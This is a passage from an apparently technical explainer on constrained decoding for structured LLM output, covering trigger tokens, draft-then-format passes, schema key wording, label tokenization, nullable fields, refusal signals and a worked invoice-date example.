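| mask after `{` or the end token | 61.9% | 89.9% | 93.5% |
| mask after the end token only | 93.4% | 91.7% | 95.1% |

Using `{` as a trigger lowered the GSM8K score by more than 30 points because it often interrupted the reasoning. Mathematical text contains many braces, for example in LaTeX fractions, which probably explains why scores on the other two tasks fell much less. A trigger should be something the model doesn't write while it is still reasoning.

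The end-token version typically added 5 to 20 tokens to the free text. Its reasoning was the same as in the two free-text rows, so its advantage over them comes entirely from extracting the answer. With four worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 91.8% on GSM8K with the text pattern and 92.4% with the trigger. The prompts never described the JSON format, which probably put masking from the first token at a disadvantage.

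The answer in the final JSON can still differ from the one in the model's reasoning. In one case reported by Nguyen and colleagues, the reasoning ended with "$52,500", but the model wrote `52` in the answer field. They don't give the cause, but a schema that forbids commas would produce this error.

They also report scores up to 32 points higher than CRANE's on GSM-Symbolic. The size of this gap is unreliable because they took CRANE's scores from the original paper, which checked formulas with a theorem prover, but graded their own results by hand and accepted different division and rounding operators as equivalent. They do identify a real weakness in CRANE's grammar, which had no `round()` function, so a model couldn't write one even in an intermediate step when a problem required rounding.

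### Writing a draft first

Draft-conditioned decoding, from Reddy and colleagues, uses two passes. The model first writes an unconstrained draft. The software then adds the draft to the prompt and masks a second output from its first token. With the draft in view, the model finds the required format less surprising. On MATH-500, the allowed mass rose from 0.46 to 0.82 for a model with one billion parameters and from 0.79 to 0.87 for one with 14 billion. Accuracy rose too:

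| Model | GSM8K: mask only | GSM8K: draft, then mask | MATH-500: mask only | MATH-500: draft, then mask | MATH-500: draft itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.2% | 39.0% | 6.0% | 19.8% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.6% | 91.3% | 43.6% | 52.8% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86.4% | 95.2% | 47.6% | 58.6% | 76.0% |

The second pass mainly has to restate the draft's answer, yet the 14B model lost 17 points doing so on MATH-500. Trouble with LaTeX backslashes inside JSON strings, which the previous section discussed, seems a more likely cause than poor reasoning. It may also help explain another of their tests, in which describing the schema lowered the 14B model's score on these problems by 5 points and adding the mask lowered it by another 23. That drop from the mask is much larger than the average reported in *The Format Tax*.

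In four models, the second pass turned a wrong draft into a right answer only 0.2% to 3.3% of the time. Short drafts also helped little. Llama 3.1 8B scored 28.6% on MATH-500 with no draft, 29.2% with a draft of at most 256 tokens and 34.8% with up to 1,024.

A second pass doesn't necessarily double the time. In a batch test on MATH-500, it raised the total from 1.57 to 1.78 minutes for the 7B model and from 1.00 to 1.36 minutes for the 1B model. A developer with computation to spare can sample several drafts, take a majority vote and format only the winner. Another option is to format every draft and pick the one with the highest path weight, but a high weight shows only that the draft was easy to format. With five drafts, a 3B model scored 50.0% with voting and 47.0% with path weight.

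Starting the mask late doesn't prevent accuracy loss in every model. A small reasoning model scored 63.2% on MATH-500 in free text and 51.2% when the mask applied only after its thinking. When a different model of the same size formatted the reasoning model's drafts, the score was 62.6%, so the reasoning model may just have been bad at writing JSON.

For a developer who runs the model, the end-token trigger adds the least overhead of these designs. CRANE needs access to the logits, which many hosted services don't provide. Developers on those services can practically use either the provider's reasoning mode or a second request for formatting. Both recovered much of the loss in *The Format Tax*. For simple classification, masking from the first token is usually fine.

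### Field order and key names

If the reasoning has to go inside the JSON, its field should come before the answer. A model writes from left to right, so an explanation after the answer can't improve that answer. The example schema in OpenAI's 2024 announcement puts `steps` before `final_answer`. The previous section described how GPT-3.5 Turbo answered before reasoning on Last Letter, which shows what can go wrong. But that test changed other things as well, so the case for putting reasoning first rests more on how generation works than on a measured effect.

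The names of the fields matter too, because the model reads each key before it writes the value. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* tested this in April 2026 with seven open models. It compared the neutral key `steps` with a key that reads "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps". The longer wording could appear in the key that the mask enforced, in the prompt's description of the schema, or in both. These are some of the results on GSM8K:

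| Model | Neutral wording | Enforced key only | Prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.3% | 89.1% | 84.2% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.1% | 79.4% | 77.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5% | 76.4% | 82.2% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.5% | 48.5% | 63.5% | 68.5% |

Changing only the enforced key raised accuracy in five of the seven models and lowered it in two, with effects from +7.8 to −12.1 points. This meant the prompt named one key while the mask forced another. The two models that lost accuracy both gained when the wording of the two matched, so the mismatch may have caused their losses. Putting the instruction only in the prompt raised accuracy for all seven models, though one gain was small enough to be chance.

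The results on MATH-500 were weaker and mostly inconclusive, but one reasoning model lost 17.8 points with the long enforced key. On GSM8K, the same model gained 6.4 points from that key with greedy decoding but lost 13.4 at a temperature of 0.8. No wording is reliably best, so it makes sense to repeat the accuracy test after renaming a field. It also makes sense to use the same keys in the prompt and the schema, and to put instructions in the prompt.

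### Labels that begin alike

Suppose a program sorts messages into `refund_request`, `refund_status` and `complaint`, and the model gives these labels probabilities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.45. The first two start with the same token, `refund`, which therefore has a probability of 0.55. Greedy decoding picks it and ends with `refund_request`, although `complaint` is the most probable label. Renaming the labels to `refund`, `status` and `complaint` gives each one a different first token, so greedy decoding compares all three at the first step.

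A label can also share its first token with an answer that isn't on the list, as "No objection" does with a plain "No". This is worse because it also distorts random sampling. Single letters avoid both problems, but the prompt has to define them, and unfamiliar labels can lower accuracy, as they did with the film reviews in the previous section. Whether two labels share a token depends on the tokenizer, which may also merge the opening quotation mark with the first few letters, so the developer should check how the labels are tokenized in the full output.

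### A legal way to say "unknown"

A required field can force the model to invent a value, as in the earlier phone-number example. Developers can create such fields without meaning to. For instance, when Anthropic's Java library turns a class into a schema, it marks every property as required, even those the developer declared optional.

The thread *Structured output generating meaningless data* on OpenAI's developer forum describes a model that filled in default values such as 1970, apparently because the request contained no text to work on. One reply suggests letting the model choose between two kinds of object, one for the data and one labelled `insufficient_info`. A program can recognise the second kind, whereas a default such as 1970 looks like real data.

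For a single missing value, `null` is simpler. In another thread, *Need Help with Conditional Optional Fields in OpenAI JSON Schema*, a developer wanted a field to appear only in some objects, but OpenAI's strict mode required every key. The recommended solution was to keep the key and let its value be either the normal type or `null`.

This is easy to get wrong when the field also has a list of permitted values. *Clarity on "Optional" Parameters in Structured Outputs* quotes an example from OpenAI's documentation in which a temperature unit may be a string or `null`, but the list of values contains only "F" and "C". JSON Schema requires a value to satisfy both conditions, so `null` is still illegal. A mask built exactly from that schema would force the model to pick a unit. To allow `null`, the list must include it too.

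### Refusals

A model may also decline a request for safety reasons, and a mask can remove the words it would use to refuse. Providers therefore report refusals outside the developer's schema. OpenAI's interface returns a separate refusal value. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude's interface returns a successful response with the stop reason "refusal" and details of the policy category.

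A program should check for these signals before it parses the JSON. A monitor that counts only failed requests will miss Claude's refusals. Automatic retries rarely help, because the same model usually refuses the same request again. These signals don't replace `null` or `insufficient_info`, because a missing invoice date isn't a safety matter.

### Choosing from a list in one pass

Some programs need only a choice from a short list. Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI released in early access on September 15, 2026, is built for this. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a conference page about the company, describes Jev's main question types. A Choice picks from options the developer has listed, a Score grades the input by the developer's criteria, and a Noul gives the probability that a claim is true. Jev answers all the questions in a request in parallel. TypeSafe trains it so that answers with a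 stated probability of 80% should be right about 80% of the time.

Goedecke (2026), in *Jev means structured output is interesting again*, gives response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds, compared with a couple of seconds for ordinary models. He argues that an ordinary model can work in much the same way if the software writes the opening of the answer, up to `"choice": "`, and the model then generates a single token under a mask that allows only the listed options. This is much faster than generating a whole JSON object because the model reads all the supplied text in parallel.

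If the options are longer than one token, Goedecke suggests numbering them or using only their first tokens where those differ, though he hasn't tried either. Numbering is safer, because a first token such as `San` would again count towards Santiago even when the model would have gone on to write San Francisco.

A transformer that answers in one pass is faster but sacrifices reasoning. Banerjee and colleagues' proof covers exactly this case, and Goedecke expects such models to stay at about the level of models that don't reason.

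Answering each question independently can also produce contradictions. A model might answer that a document isn't an invoice and still choose an invoice date for it. In ordinary JSON, the second field would depend on the first. With independent questions, the developer has to write the condition into the question or check the answers for consistency.

One-pass choice suits sorting large numbers of items before a closer review. The recruitment company Jack & Jill uses Jev to score 6,000 candidates per job and passes the top 2,000 to another model. In a test on 150 jobs, Jev's shortlists kept 94.6% of the candidates whom hiring managers later asked to meet, compared with 93.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The cost per 1,000 candidates fell from about 76 cents to 9 cents. These figures come from TypeSafe. A filter that keeps a third of the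 candidates can also tolerate many small errors.

### An invoice without a date

Suppose a program extracts invoice dates, and one invoice says only "Payment due 14 June 2026". The developer's first schema has one required field:

```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {"date": {"type": "string", "format": "date"}},
 "required": ["date"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
```

The prompt asks for the date but doesn't mention JSON, and the mask applies from the first token. The probabilities here are illustrative. At the start of the output, the model gives `{` a probability of 0.02. At the start of the value, it gives `null` 0.55, `"Unknown` 0.20, `"2026` 0.20 and other illegal tokens 0.05. Only `"2026` can begin a date, so the mask removes the other tokens and the program always receives the due date.

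The table shows the effect of four changes, each added to the ones before it. For simplicity, we assume the first two don't change the model's probabilities for the value.

| Version | Allowed mass at the first token | Model's probability of `null` | Model's probability of `"2026` | Allowed mass at the value | Result is `null` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first schema | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0% |
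| prompt describes the JSON | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0% |
| schema allows `null` | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 73% |
| clearer key and instruction | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.97 | 91% |
| supporting quote comes first | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 98% |

Describing the JSON in the prompt makes the opening brace almost fifty times as probable, but the program still gets the wrong date every time. The only remaining sign of this error is the allowed mass of 0.20 at the value, where the most probable forbidden token is `null`. Allowing `null` fixes the error. Allowing any string instead would raise the allowed mass only to 0.40, and the output would be "Unknown" half the time and the due date the other half.

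Sampling still returns the due date 27% of the time, partly because the key `date` could mean either date. The developer renames it `invoice_date` and adds to the prompt that a due date doesn't count and that `null` means the invoice gives no date of issue. The last change adds a field in which the model first copies the words that state the date of issue, if there are any:

```
{"type": "object",
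 "properties": {
   "issue_date_quote": {"type": ["string", "null"]},
   "invoice_date": {"anyOf": [{"type": "string", "format": "date"},
                              {"type": "null"}]}},
 "required": ["issue_date_quote", "invoice_date"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
```

The quote takes a few more tokens, but a program can check that it occurs in the invoice, and a reviewer who sees "Payment due" next to a date will notice the mistake. The program should also check the date, since an engine may not fully enforce `format`. A developer in the forum thread about meaningless data reported invalid addresses in a field with the email format.

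The test set also needs invoices that do state a date. Once the schema allows `null`, the model can return it when the date is present but hard to find, and the allowed mass will still stay close to 1.
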